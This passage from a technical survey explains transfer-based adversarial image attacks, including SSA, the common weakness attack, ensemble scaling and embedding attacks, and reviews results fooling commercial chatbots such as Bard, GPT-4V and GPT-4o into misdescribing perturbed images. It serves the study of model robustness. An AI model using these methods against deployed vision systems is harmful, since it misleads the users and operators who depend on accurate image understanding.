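Here T is the random change, which the attacker redraws at each step. Shrinking a picture of a dog slightly still leaves a picture of a dog, so the surrogate should give it the same label. Applying T before the surrogate gives a slightly different classifier for the same task, and a perturbation that works with many draws of T cannot depend on the exact position of every pixel.

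Translation averages the gradients from shifted copies of the image. A convolutional network responds to a shifted image almost as it does to the original, so the gradient for a shifted image is roughly a shifted copy of the original gradient. Averaging these shifted copies amounts to blurring, so the original method blurs a single gradient rather than computing one for every shift. Li, Guo and colleagues found that shifting the images themselves works better than this shortcut. Scaling multiplies all the pixel values by various factors and averages the gradients. A related method, Admix, also mixes in a faint copy of an image from another class but keeps the original label.

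These changes work well together. Li, Guo and colleagues used each of ten classifiers in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other nine, with a budget of 8. They measured the victims' remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The ordinary iterative attack left the victims with an average accuracy of 91.6%. Combining random noise, resizing, translation, a form of momentum and randomly removing patches from the perturbation reduced it to 42.4%. Replacing that form of momentum with either of two others changed the result by less than 0.1 points. More variety did not always help, as adding scaling raised the victims' accuracy to 43.1% and adding Admix raised it to 44.1%. The pictures may have become too unlike ordinary photographs for the surrogate's gradients to be useful.

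### The spectrum simulation attack

Long, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (2022) that changes to the pixels do not produce enough variety. Models tend to rely on similar regions of a picture, because the main object is in the same place for all of them, but they differ more in the frequencies they rely on. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies are fine detail.

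Their spectrum simulation attack (SSA) therefore varies the frequencies. At each step, it does the following:

1. It adds random noise ξ to the current image.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns. The result is a table of coefficients, one for the strength of each pattern.
3. It multiplies every coefficient by its own random factor, somewhat above or below 1. M is the table of these factors.
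4. It applies the inverse transform (IDCT) to turn the coefficients back into a picture.
5. It computes the surrogate's gradient for that picture, repeats the process with new random values, and averages the gradients. It then takes an ordinary step within the budget.

The first four operations are

T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In a picture with only two pixels, 100 and 60, the DCT amounts to taking the average, 80, and half the difference, 20, apart from a constant factor. Suppose the noise is zero and the random factors are 0.9 and 1.25. The two numbers become 72 and 25, and the inverse transform returns pixels of 72 + 25 = 97 and 72 − 25 = 47. The new picture is darker on average and has more contrast, but its content is the same.

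To explain why this imitates having several surrogates, Long and colleagues defined a spectrum saliency map S, the gradient of the loss with respect to the DCT coefficients. It measures how strongly the model's loss depends on each frequency. The maps of four classifiers they examined differed considerably. Changing the input as above turns the surrogate's map into

S′ = (S + K) ⊙ M

where K is the change that comes from computing the gradient at a slightly different picture. A factor of 0.6 for some frequency, for instance, makes the surrogate seem to depend on it only 0.6 times as much. Each set of random factors thus yields the gradient of a model with somewhat different preferences, and the average favours perturbations that suit many of them.

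The algebra proves only that the maps change. The evidence that they come to resemble a particular victim's map is experimental. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the momentum attack fooled five other convolutional networks on an average of 45.4% of the images, and adding SSA raised this to 83.9%. In a comparison without momentum, applying the same random changes directly to the pixels, with no DCT, gave an average success rate 15 percentage points lower than SSA. The gain therefore comes partly from changing the frequencies, not only from averaging many gradients.

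### Attacks on intermediate features

A classifier's last layer turns its features into labels, and different networks may do this differently even when their earlier layers detect similar things. Feature-level attacks therefore alter the values in a middle layer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe one called the feature importance-aware attack (FIA). It first computes how much each feature contributes to the correct label, averaging over many randomly altered copies of the image. Features of the object itself tend to keep their importance across the copies, while the surrogate's quirks tend to average out. With these averages as weights wᵢ for the features fᵢ, the attack reduces a weighted sum:

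new δ = Clip( old δ − α · sign( gradient of Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(x + δ) ) )

The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) weakens features that support the correct label and strengthens those that count against it. It calculates each feature's importance by adding up the feature's contribution along a path from a reference image to the real one.

Li, Guo and colleagues found that NAA's benefit depends on the rest of the attack. Adding it to the ordinary iterative attack reduced the victim models' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%, but adding it to their strong combination of techniques did not help (42.6%, compared with 42.4% without it). Adding FIA to the strong combination weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 54.1%.

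Li, Guo and colleagues allowed a budget of only 8, which may explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues found that FIA and NAA weaken more than most other attacks when the budget shrinks. In one example, another attack needed only a small budget to change the label of a photograph from "dam" to "groyne", a similar structure. The victim still recognised the dam when FIA and NAA used that budget. They needed a larger one to succeed, because replacing an object's features takes more change than pushing a picture into a similar category.

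### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues' ensembles, described in the previous section, averaged the probabilities that the surrogates gave. The momentum paper proposed averaging the losses instead, or the logits, which are the raw scores before a classifier converts them to probabilities. For K surrogates, averaging the losses means raising

(1/K) · Σ Lₖ(x + δ)

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging losses matters when the surrogates disagree. Suppose that in a targeted attack one surrogate gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average probability is 0.45, and its loss, the negative logarithm, is only 0.8. The separate losses are 0.1 and 6.9, which average 3.5. Averaging the losses therefore pushes the attack much harder to fool the second surrogate.

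Wang and colleagues found that momentum attacks computed on ResNet-50 alone fooled four vision transformers on 22.8% of the images on average. Averaging over ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks raised this to 54.4%. SSA with ResNet-50 alone reached 67.8%, which supports the idea that SSA can replace additional surrogates. The comparison somewhat favors SSA, because SSA computes many more gradients at each step and the ensemble contained no transformer.

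Wang and colleagues conclude that more elaborate ways of combining surrogates beat simple averaging, but their figures give this little support. SVRE, which corrects for differences between the surrogates' gradients, reached 54.2% on the transformers, and AdaEA, which adjusts the surrogates' weights, reached about the same. CWA, the other half of SSA-CWA, reached only 39.7%. The clear improvement came from MBA, at 71.0%. It fine-tunes the surrogate and draws many slightly different versions of it, so its advantage may come from more varied models.

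### Comparisons under equal conditions

New attacks often look better in the papers that introduce them than in independent tests. Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on the same 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, with a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the average untargeted success rate when adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 are tested on three other convolutional networks and the four vision transformers. The methods listed below momentum also use it.

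| Attack | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| Scaling | 62.2% | 38.3% |
| Random resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Admix | 75.1% | 50.6% |
| SSA | 86.1% | 67.8% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Momentum and most forms of input variation clearly raise transfer, but translation does not, at least in the blurred form that Wang and colleagues tested. OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, raises transfer far more than the other techniques.

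Later methods are not always better. Several gradient-based attacks published after variance tuning, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, performed worse than variance tuning did. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that random resizing still beat some of its successors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which researchers test a new method only against weak or unrelated ones. Their own benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so part of the lead of SSA and OPS may come from using more computing time.

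Success rates against defended models are also easy to misread. One adversarially trained model mislabelled about 40% of the images under almost every attack, including the weakest. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, even if the model would have mislabelled the original image too, so the attacks probably did not cause most of these errors.

Some laboratory conditions also make attacks easier than they would be against a real service. Wang and colleagues note that many studies test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. Li, Guo and colleagues found that the resizing and cropping classifiers normally apply to their inputs weakened the attacks slightly. In one test, these steps raised the attacked classifiers' accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%.

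### Between convolutional networks and transformers

The gap between the two columns of the table matters for VLMs because most of their image encoders are transformers. With momentum alone, the success rate is less than half as high on transformers as on convolutional networks. With SSA it is about a fifth lower on transformers, and with OPS it is almost the same. Stronger attacks seem to rely less on properties specific to convolutional networks.

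Using a transformer as the surrogate reduces the problem. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TGR, an attack designed for transformers, fooled convolutional networks on 68.9% of the images and other transformers on 68.5%. Li, Guo and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they ran the same attack in both directions. Convolutional victims kept an accuracy of 28% to 37% when the surrogate was the transformer ViT-B, while transformer victims kept 37% to 48% when it was ResNet-50.

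Still, the type of network is a poor guide to how well attacks transfer between a particular pair of models. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 pairs and found high transfer between ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, and the transformer Swin. Training also matters. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. When Li, Guo and colleagues tested one attack designed for transformers, it reduced victims' accuracy to 35.9% with ViT-B as the surrogate and to 18.6% with DeiT-B.

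Zheng and colleagues propose a better predictor of transfer, adversarial divergence, which measures how much the perturbations that fool one model differ from those that fool another. Transfer was high between pairs of models with low divergence. Like gradient alignment, adversarial divergence requires information about the victim model.

### Targeted attacks on classifiers

The ranking changes for targeted attacks, which must make the victim output a chosen label. OPS, the best untargeted attack in the table, succeeded on only 24.3% of images against the convolutional networks and 23.2% against the transformers, even though Wang and colleagues allowed many more steps for targeted attacks. L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to use at each step, succeeded on 82.8% and 73.7%.

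Wang and colleagues say that input-variation methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than those designed for untargeted ones. L2T is an exception. It was designed for untargeted attacks but had a higher average success rate than every targeted input-variation method they tested. The strongest of those targeted methods, Everywhere Attack, reached 60.5% on the convolutional networks and 49.1% on the transformers. It attacks small regions of the image separately to place many copies of the target's features across it, so that a victim model is likely to detect the target whichever region it attends to.

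Simple averaging over surrogates more than doubled untargeted success on the four transformers, but in targeted attacks it produced the target label on less than 1% of the images for each of them. Liu and colleagues' ensembles had achieved much higher targeted success, but they changed the images more and were tested only on convolutional networks.

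## SSA-CWA and the 2023 tests on Bard, GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot

An attacker can usually use only a few surrogate models, and an image that fools them on average may still fail on another model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed the common weakness attack (CWA) for this situation in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. CWA looks for an image that works well against each surrogate individually and keeps working when its pixels change slightly. The 2023 tests on commercial chatbots used SSA-CWA, which combines CWA with the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), a method that varies the image's frequencies.

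### Flatness and distance

Let Jᵢ(x) be the logarithm of the probability that classifier i gives to the correct label of image x. The attacker wants this to be low on average over every classifier that might be the victim, not just over the surrogates. Chen and colleagues approximate Jᵢ around pᵢ, the local minimum of that classifier nearest to x. The gradient is zero there, so the surface looks like a bowl:

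Jᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

Hᵢ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how strongly the loss surface curves in each direction. Jᵢ(pᵢ) is the lowest loss the attacker could reach against classifier i alone. The rest is the extra loss from using one image against many classifiers, since no image can minimize the loss for all of them. For a one-pixel image, a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3 from the minimum add ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 to the loss. Reducing the distance to 1 lowers the added loss to 1. Keeping the distance at 3 but reducing the curvature to 0.5 lowers it to 2.25.

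Chen and colleagues leave Jᵢ(pᵢ) alone, citing proofs that the local minima of neural networks are almost as good as the global one. Those proofs concern a network's weights during training, not the pixels of an image, so this step is an analogy. For the price, they prove an upper bound:

average of (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ) ≤ (average of ‖Hᵢ‖) × (average of ‖x − pᵢ‖²)

The norm ‖Hᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a small value means a flat surface. The bound thus separates flatness from distance, and Chen and colleagues call an image a common weakness when both averages are small.

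Splitting the average in this way assumes that curvature and distance have zero covariance across models. Suppose one model has a curvature of 1 and a squared distance of 1, and another has 4 and 4. The true average is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, but the bound gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which is too low. If the distances are swapped, so that the model with the higher curvature is nearer, the true average is (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and the bound holds. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption only by intuition, arguing that the two should be independent because curvature describes the shape of a surface and distance describes a shift of it.

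The bowl-shaped approximation is also idealised, because it omits the linear term. The lowest point an attacker can reach within a pixel budget often lies on the edge of that budget, where the gradient, and therefore the linear term, isn't zero.

This analysis concerns the average over possible victims, but the attacker can measure only the surrogates. Chen and colleagues connect the two in a simple case where the minima of all models are normally distributed around a common centre. If the surrogates' minima lie close together, this suggests that the victims' minima do too. The argument depends on the surrogates and victims coming from the same population. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* rejects that assumption for a pair such as ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which differ in design and training strategy even if they were trained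 on the same images.

### How CWA pursues both

Minimising the curvature directly would take third derivatives of the network. CWA uses a cheaper method from the training of networks, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, the attacker first moves the image a short distance r in the wrong direction, the one that raises J fastest:

x′ = Clip( x + r · sign( gradient of J at x ) )

The attacker then computes the gradient at x′ and uses it to move downhill. A short move uphill raises the loss sharply in a narrow valley but only slightly in a broad one, so repeatedly using the gradient from the worst nearby point steers the image towards broad valleys.

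For the distance, Chen and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient in a bowl is gᵢ = Hᵢ(x − pᵢ). The distance to the minimum is then at most ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖ · ‖gᵢ‖. For n surrogates, the squared lengths of the gradients satisfy

Σ ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖Σ gᵢ‖² − 2 Σ gᵢ · gⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs. At the image that is best for the ensemble as a whole, the gradients cancel and ‖Σ gᵢ‖² is zero. This leaves

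average of ‖x − pᵢ‖² ≤ −(2M/n) · Σ gᵢ · gⱼ

where M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖². Suppose that two surrogates have the gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0). These cancel, so simple averaging stops, although each surrogate would gain if the image moved further its way. The dot product is −9 and the bound is 9M. At another image where averaging would also stop, the gradients might be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a dot product of −1 and a bound of M. That image is the better choice, and raising the dot product leads towards it.

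However, flattening the surface tightens the bound on the loss added by distance from the optimum but loosens the bound on the distance itself. In a shallow bowl, a point with a small gradient can still be far from the bottom, so M is large. The theory explains CWA's two aims, but it doesn't prove that pursuing both must improve transfer.

The cosine similarity encourager (CSE) increases the agreement between the surrogates' gradients without computing second derivatives. Within each step, it attacks the surrogates one after another. It first moves the image by −βg₁, where g₁ is the first surrogate's gradient and β is small. The second surrogate's gradient at the new position is approximately g₂ − βH₂g₁, where H₂ is that surrogate's Hessian. Moving against this gradient therefore also pushes the image along H₂g₁. The gradient of the dot product g₁ · g₂ is H₂g₁ + H₁g₂, so this extra push raises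 the dot product when averaged over both orders of the surrogates. Dividing each gradient by its length turns the dot product into a cosine and gives each surrogate equal weight.

This derivation holds only for very small moves. In the experiments, a single move before clipping was longer than any perturbation the budget allows. Success also rose with move length, up to a point. The equal weighting of surrogates may therefore contribute as much to success as the agreement of their gradients.

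CWA combines the two procedures. Each step makes the uphill move on the whole ensemble, then one move for each surrogate in turn, and adds the resulting displacement to the running total of a momentum attack. SSA-CWA also averages each surrogate's gradient over many frequency-altered copies of the image. This averaging makes it slow. In Chen and colleagues' timings, SSA-CWA took 26.3 seconds, compared with 18.5 for SSA, 1.8 for CWA with momentum and 0.8 for momentum alone.

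### Tests on 31 classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested the attack, untargeted, on 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition with a budget of 16. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, a ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12. The 31 victims were 16 ordinary classifiers, eight adversarially trained ones and seven with other defences, such as cleaning the image first. SSA-CWA fooled most of the ordinary classifiers on more than 99% of the images. CWA's success rate against adversarially trained ResNets was about 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks.

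A set of runs without momentum separates the contributions of the two procedures. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack, without momentum | 16 ordinary classifiers | 8 adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 70% | 30% |
| SAM only | 84% | 36% |
| CSE only | 90% | 74% |
| CWA (both) | 85% | 77% |

SAM helps mostly against ordinary classifiers. Nearly all of the large gain against adversarially trained classifiers comes from CSE. Adding SAM to CSE makes the attack slightly worse on ordinary classifiers, but Chen and colleagues found that with momentum, the combination did better than either SAM or CSE alone.

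They suggest that CSE is strong because it preserves the gradient of a surrogate that is similar to the victim, which the other surrogates' gradients can outweigh in simple averaging. The results on XCiT-M12, a larger adversarially trained relative of one surrogate, fit this explanation. The momentum attack fooled it on 23% of the images, and CWA fooled it on 78%.

Another of their experiments tests the explanation by removing the two adversarially trained surrogates and leaving only the four ordinary ResNets. Averaged over groups of victims, the results were:

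| Victims | SSA | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ordinary convolutional networks | 97% | 99% |
| 3 ordinary transformers | 84% | 77% |
| 8 adversarially trained classifiers | 49% | 45% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that SSA-CWA remains the best attack with these less varied surrogates. This is true for convolutional networks, but adding CWA weakened SSA on victims that resemble none of the surrogates. CWA also lowered the momentum attack's success on the three transformers from 58% to 53%. Similarly, in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, CWA did worse than simple averaging on transformers when all the surrogates were convolutional. With a different set of four convolutional surrogates, SSA and SSA-CWA performed about the same on transformers and adversarially trained models.

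CWA has a clearer advantage over simple averaging in object detection. Chen and colleagues used CWA with two surrogate detectors to compute a patch that hides people from detectors. The patch reduced the average precision of eight detectors, including the two surrogates, to 9.9%, compared with 31.5% for a patch computed by simple averaging.

The measured gradients only modestly support the proposed mechanism. CSE is meant to increase the cosine between the surrogates' gradients, but CWA raised its average only from 0.185 to 0.193. The average cosine between surrogate and victim gradients rose from 0.024 to 0.032. By the alignment formula of Demontis and colleagues, this second increase would make a small step on the surrogates about a third more effective on the victims.

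Whether flatness improves transfer is also disputed. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared how much the loss varies around adversarial images with how well the images transfer. On Inception-v3, the rank correlation was −1, so less variation always went with better transfer. *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024) derives a bound under which flatter images don't necessarily transfer better. The two findings are compatible, because attacks that average many gradients tend to produce flat images but may transfer well for other reasons.

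### From classifiers to chatbots

SSA-CWA needs only a gradient from each surrogate, so an attacker can replace the classifiers with image encoders. Dong and colleagues did this in September 2023 to attack the July version of Google's Bard. They took 100 images from the NIPS 2017 competition and, within a perturbation budget of 16, pushed each image's embedding as far as possible from the original's in three encoders at once: ViT-B/16, a CLIP encoder and the encoder in the open VLM BLIP-2. They then asked Bard to describe each image.

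Bard misidentified the main object in 22 of the 100 adversarial images and refused to describe another five. It made no such errors on the unaltered images and refused one. It described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face, and an ostrich crossing a dirt road as a group of people walking. The images that fooled Bard still did so when the researchers reworded the request, for example by asking for a brief description. This is to be expected if the attack alters the image encoder's output, although all the requests were for descriptions of some kind.

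In a separate attack, Dong and colleagues used three complete VLMs (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) as surrogates and made them assign a high probability to a chosen sentence. It succeeded on Bard in only 10% of cases. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and that Bard's language model was probably much larger than the surrogates'. Their explanation is plausible, but the two attacks also differ in other ways. The three VLMs share one type of image encoder, so the ensemble was less varied than it looks. It is also harder to steer three models to a particular sentence than to move an embedding away from its starting point.

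The same 100 images from the embedding attack were then tested on Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and in October on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a sample of 100.

| Chatbot | Wrong on unaltered images | Wrong on adversarial images | 95% interval | Adversarial images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 15–31% | 5% |
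| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 18–35% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 36–55% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 78–91% | 0% |

The 2023 tests gave the first substantial results for commercial VLMs. They showed that perturbations computed on three public encoders, without querying the targets, changed the answers of four systems whose designs were secret. ERNIE Bot, for example, described a beetle as a town and a cup of coffee as a watch.

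The ranking of the four systems is less certain. Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust, but the intervals for Bard and Bing Chat overlap almost completely. Refusals also complicate the comparison because the scoring rule doesn't count them as errors, so a system that refuses more images has fewer chances to be wrong. Bing Chat refused 30 images, apparently because it detected the noise, and got 26 of the remaining 70 wrong, or 37%. Excluding refusals, Bard got 22 of 95 wrong, or 23%. GPT-4V refused none, and Dong and colleagues attribute its higher error rate to its tendency to give vague descriptions where Bing Chat would have refused. The scoring rule also doesn't reflect that, for a worried operator, a refusal to describe a noisy image is more useful than a guess.

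### What the 2023 figures can support

The attack was untargeted, so the attacker did not choose the woman's face or the watch. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could make a chatbot report a specific falsehood. Li and colleagues later measured low targeted scores for SSA-CWA.

Dong and colleagues used only the unaltered images as a control. They did not test images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, which would have shown how many errors came from loss of image quality alone. In early experiments on transfer, random noise rarely had much effect on classifiers, so loss of quality is unlikely to explain an error rate of 86%, though it could account for some of the vaguer answers.

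Dong and colleagues also compared different sets of surrogates on Bard, using only 20 images. Attacks using one encoder succeeded on at most one image (0% to 5%), those using two succeeded on two or three (10% to 15%), and those using all three succeeded on four (20%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 42%). Theory and the work on classifiers would predict this trend, but the sample is too small to show which encoder contributes most.

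Chen and colleagues report an earlier, shorter run in the CWA paper. They attacked Bard with the same three encoders, objective and number of images, but a fiftieth of the steps. At a budget of 16, SSA-CWA caused three kinds of failure: misdescription in 12% of cases, refusal in 4%, and what they called blindness in 27%. Misdescription rose to 22% in the later test, probably because of the longer run, though Bard itself may have changed in between. If blindness also counted as success, the short run would score 39% and look better than the long one.

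The short run is also the only one of these tests that compares SSA-CWA with SSA on a commercial chatbot. At a budget of 32, Bard misdescribed 28% of the images with SSA-CWA and 20% with SSA. A difference of eight images in 100 could easily be chance. The tests on Bard therefore show that the combined attack works, but not that the common weakness part is responsible.

Nobody can now repeat the measurements on the same systems. Google renamed Bard in 2024 and has replaced the models behind it several times, and the tested versions of the other three chatbots are also out of date.

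### Adding more surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, examined the number of surrogates on a much larger scale. (The group is not the one behind the 2016 experiments on ensembles, although the surnames match.) They used SSA-CWA in targeted attacks, with 64 public classifiers available as surrogates, 100 images and a budget of 8. The targets were five labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. Over most of the range, the success rate on classifiers outside the ensemble followed

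ASR = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, α depends on the victim and the target, and C on the details of the attack. Every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. If going from one surrogate to two adds five points, going from 32 to 64 also adds five, at the cost of 32 further models.

Liu and colleagues found the formula empirically. They also use the central limit theorem to prove that the best image for T surrogates approaches the best image for all models at a rate of 1/√T, and that the excess loss shrinks at a rate of 1/T. The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the population of possible victims. They acknowledge that public models trained on ImageNet violate this assumption and that the theorem does not directly yield the logarithmic formula. The formula must also fail with enough surrogates, because success cannot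 exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, they had to reduce the perturbation budget to 2 to see the pattern, since larger perturbations quickly fooled the victims every time. For most target labels, the fitted lines missed the measured success rates by about five or six percentage points, judging by the reported mean squared errors.

Simple averaging benefits less from a large ensemble. Liu and colleagues found that, under the momentum attack, the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew from one surrogate to 30. They attribute this to gradient conflict, in which the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in almost random directions and cancel out.

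If the gradients from T surrogates have length 1 and are all at right angles, their average has length 1/√T, which is 0.5 for four surrogates and 0.125 for 64. The momentum attack rescales the gradient before each step, so the shorter length alone would not stop it. The direction is a greater problem, because the cosine between the average and each individual gradient is also 1/√T. With 64 surrogates, a step along the average therefore improves the attack on each surrogate by only an eighth as much as a step of the same size along that surrogate's own gradient. If the gradients agree slightly, with a cosine of 0.02 between each pair, the fraction rises to about 0.19.

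Attacks designed to reconcile the surrogates' gradients, including CWA and SVRE, did not show this decline, and only they followed the logarithmic pattern. The momentum attack's success also rose with more surrogates, but by less, so gradient conflict reduces the benefit of extra surrogates under simple averaging without eliminating it. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) avoids much of this problem by attacking a different small selection of surrogates at each step. With four surrogates per step under a momentum attack, success kept rising as the pool grew from four to 40, though more slowly after 20.

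*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also found that a mixture of model families generally transferred better than the same number of models from one family. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives a theoretical reason. It splits the attack's shortfall on unseen victim models into two parts, one that shrinks when the attack on the surrogates is strong and one that shrinks when the surrogates are diverse. These two goals partly conflict, because a very diverse set of surrogates is harder to fool all at once.

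Liu and colleagues then tested their images on three open VLMs, including LLaVA. With classifiers as surrogates, the success rate again grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, but varied greatly between models and targets. For commercial models, they instead used 12 encoders as surrogates, mostly from the CLIP family, and moved each image's embedding towards that of a target picture. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged that the victim model's description mentioned the target. The table gives the averages over the five targets, with the range in brackets.

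| Victim | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% (22–58%) | 86% (52–99%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% (18–56%) | 73% (42–91%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% (16–40%) | 78% (50–92%) |

These rates are far above those of 2023, even though the attack had to make the model mention a chosen object. The larger and better-matched ensemble is one likely reason, but the scoring also differs. A description counts as a success if it mentions a cat anywhere, even beside the original object or in a remark about a strange texture. A stricter rule, which also rejects any description that mentions noise or editing, gave success rates of just over 30% for most targets at a budget of 8. Success also varied by target, and "car" was the hardest of the five for every model in the table.

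As the ensemble grew, the perturbations began to look like the target. With a perturbation budget of 64, large enough to make the pattern clear, Liu and colleagues could see fur for cats, tyres for cars and antlers for deer. This suggests that a perturbation that works on many models must rely on features that nearly all of them use, including some that people recognise.

### What replaced SSA-CWA

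M-Attack displaced SSA-CWA on commercial VLMs in 2025. Li and colleagues used SSA-CWA as one of the baselines for M-Attack. They criticised the appearance of SSA-CWA's images, in which the perturbation shows rough shapes without fine detail and stands out sharply against the original. M-Attack keeps the ensemble of public encoders and the attack on embeddings but drops the search for flat regions and nearby minima.

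*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* continues that search on classifiers. It replaces CWA's single uphill step on the whole ensemble with a separate step for each surrogate, and it selects surrogates with varied weaknesses. In tests against 23 earlier attacks, its success rates were significantly higher.

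## M-Attack and the 2025 tests on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

Li and colleagues released M-Attack in March 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. Its basic aim is to move an image's embedding towards that of a target picture. They acknowledge in their abstract that this was not new, and three earlier attacks on VLMs had the same aim: AttackVLM in 2023, and AdvDiffVLM and AnyAttack in 2024.

### AttackVLM and the target picture

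For their attack AttackVLM, Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of target, a sentence and a picture of what it describes. An attacker who starts from a sentence has no such picture, so Zhao and colleagues generated one with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They distrusted sentences as targets because earlier research suggested that VLMs may ignore word order in captions, and so see little difference between "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog".

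On the surrogate, ViT-B/32, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.313 to their own sentences. Adversarial images aimed at those pictures scored about the same, but images aimed directly at the sentences scored far higher than the pictures themselves. The attack had evidently found patterns that score higher on this encoder than real pictures of the subject, but probably wouldn't on other models. Zhao and colleagues interpret the poorer transfer of these images as overfitting.

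Even so, aiming at the picture worked very unevenly across the open VLMs. The similarity of the reply to the target sentence rose from 0.450 to 0.755 on BLIP and from 0.402 to 0.700 on UniDiffuser, but only from 0.452 to 0.543 on BLIP-2 and from 0.461 to 0.476 on Img2Prompt. The two large gains came on models closely related to the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP models as surrogates, and UniDiffuser contains the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32. On less closely related models, the attack often changed the description only slightly.

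Zhao and colleagues also amplified their perturbations tenfold and had UniDiffuser caption the result, but found no trace of the target in either the pattern or the caption. The perturbation budget was only 8, half what later studies allow. Still, a perturbation could apparently steer a VLM towards a target without resembling that target, at least when the surrogate and the victim were similar. The M-Attack paper later concluded that attacking commercial models required more recognisable perturbations.

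### A diffusion model and a noise generator

AdvDiffVLM tries to make the changes look natural. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures in small steps. They add some noise to the original picture and let the diffusion model remove it, but adjust each step:

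direction of the step = denoising direction + s · (gradient of the similarity to the target picture)

The factor s sets the strength of the adjustment. The similarity comes from four CLIP encoders, and those whose similarity is changing quickly get less weight so that the attack makes progress on all four. At each step, a mask also restores parts of the original image, especially those that matter most for recognising it. The diffusion model tends to produce changes that could belong in a real picture, which Guo and colleagues expected to transfer better than noise.

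The AdvDiffVLM paper tested 100 images on four commercial chatbots and counted a success when the description included the target's main object. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 37% of the images with GPT-4V, 17% with Gemini, 26% with Microsoft's Copilot and 58% with ERNIE Bot, compared with 35%, 12%, 25% and 50% for SIA-CWA, which combines CWA with a method that transforms blocks of the image separately. With only 100 images, chance could explain any of these differences between the two attacks. AdvDiffVLM had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 139 seconds per image compared with 732 for SIA-CWA. It has no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so its results are not directly comparable with those of attacks that limit the change to 16.

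*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaces the optimisation for each image with a trained network, which takes the embedding of a target picture and produces a perturbation in one pass. Adding this perturbation to an unrelated picture should make an encoder give it an embedding close to the target's. The training needs no labels, because any picture can serve as a target. Zhang and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, without the captions.

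In a batch of n pictures, let zᵢ be the embedding of target i, and let aᵢ be the embedding of the unrelated picture after the network has added the perturbation for target i. Training lowers the loss

−(1/n) · Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ · aᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · aⱼ / τ) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches. Take a batch of two, with τ = 0.5. If target 1 has a similarity of 0.6 to its own adversarial image and 0.2 to the other one, the fraction is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69, and the loss for that target is 0.37. Raising the first similarity to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.26. Lowering the second to 0 has exactly the same effect, because only the difference between them counts. The network therefore learns perturbations that distinguish one target from another, as well as resembling the right one.

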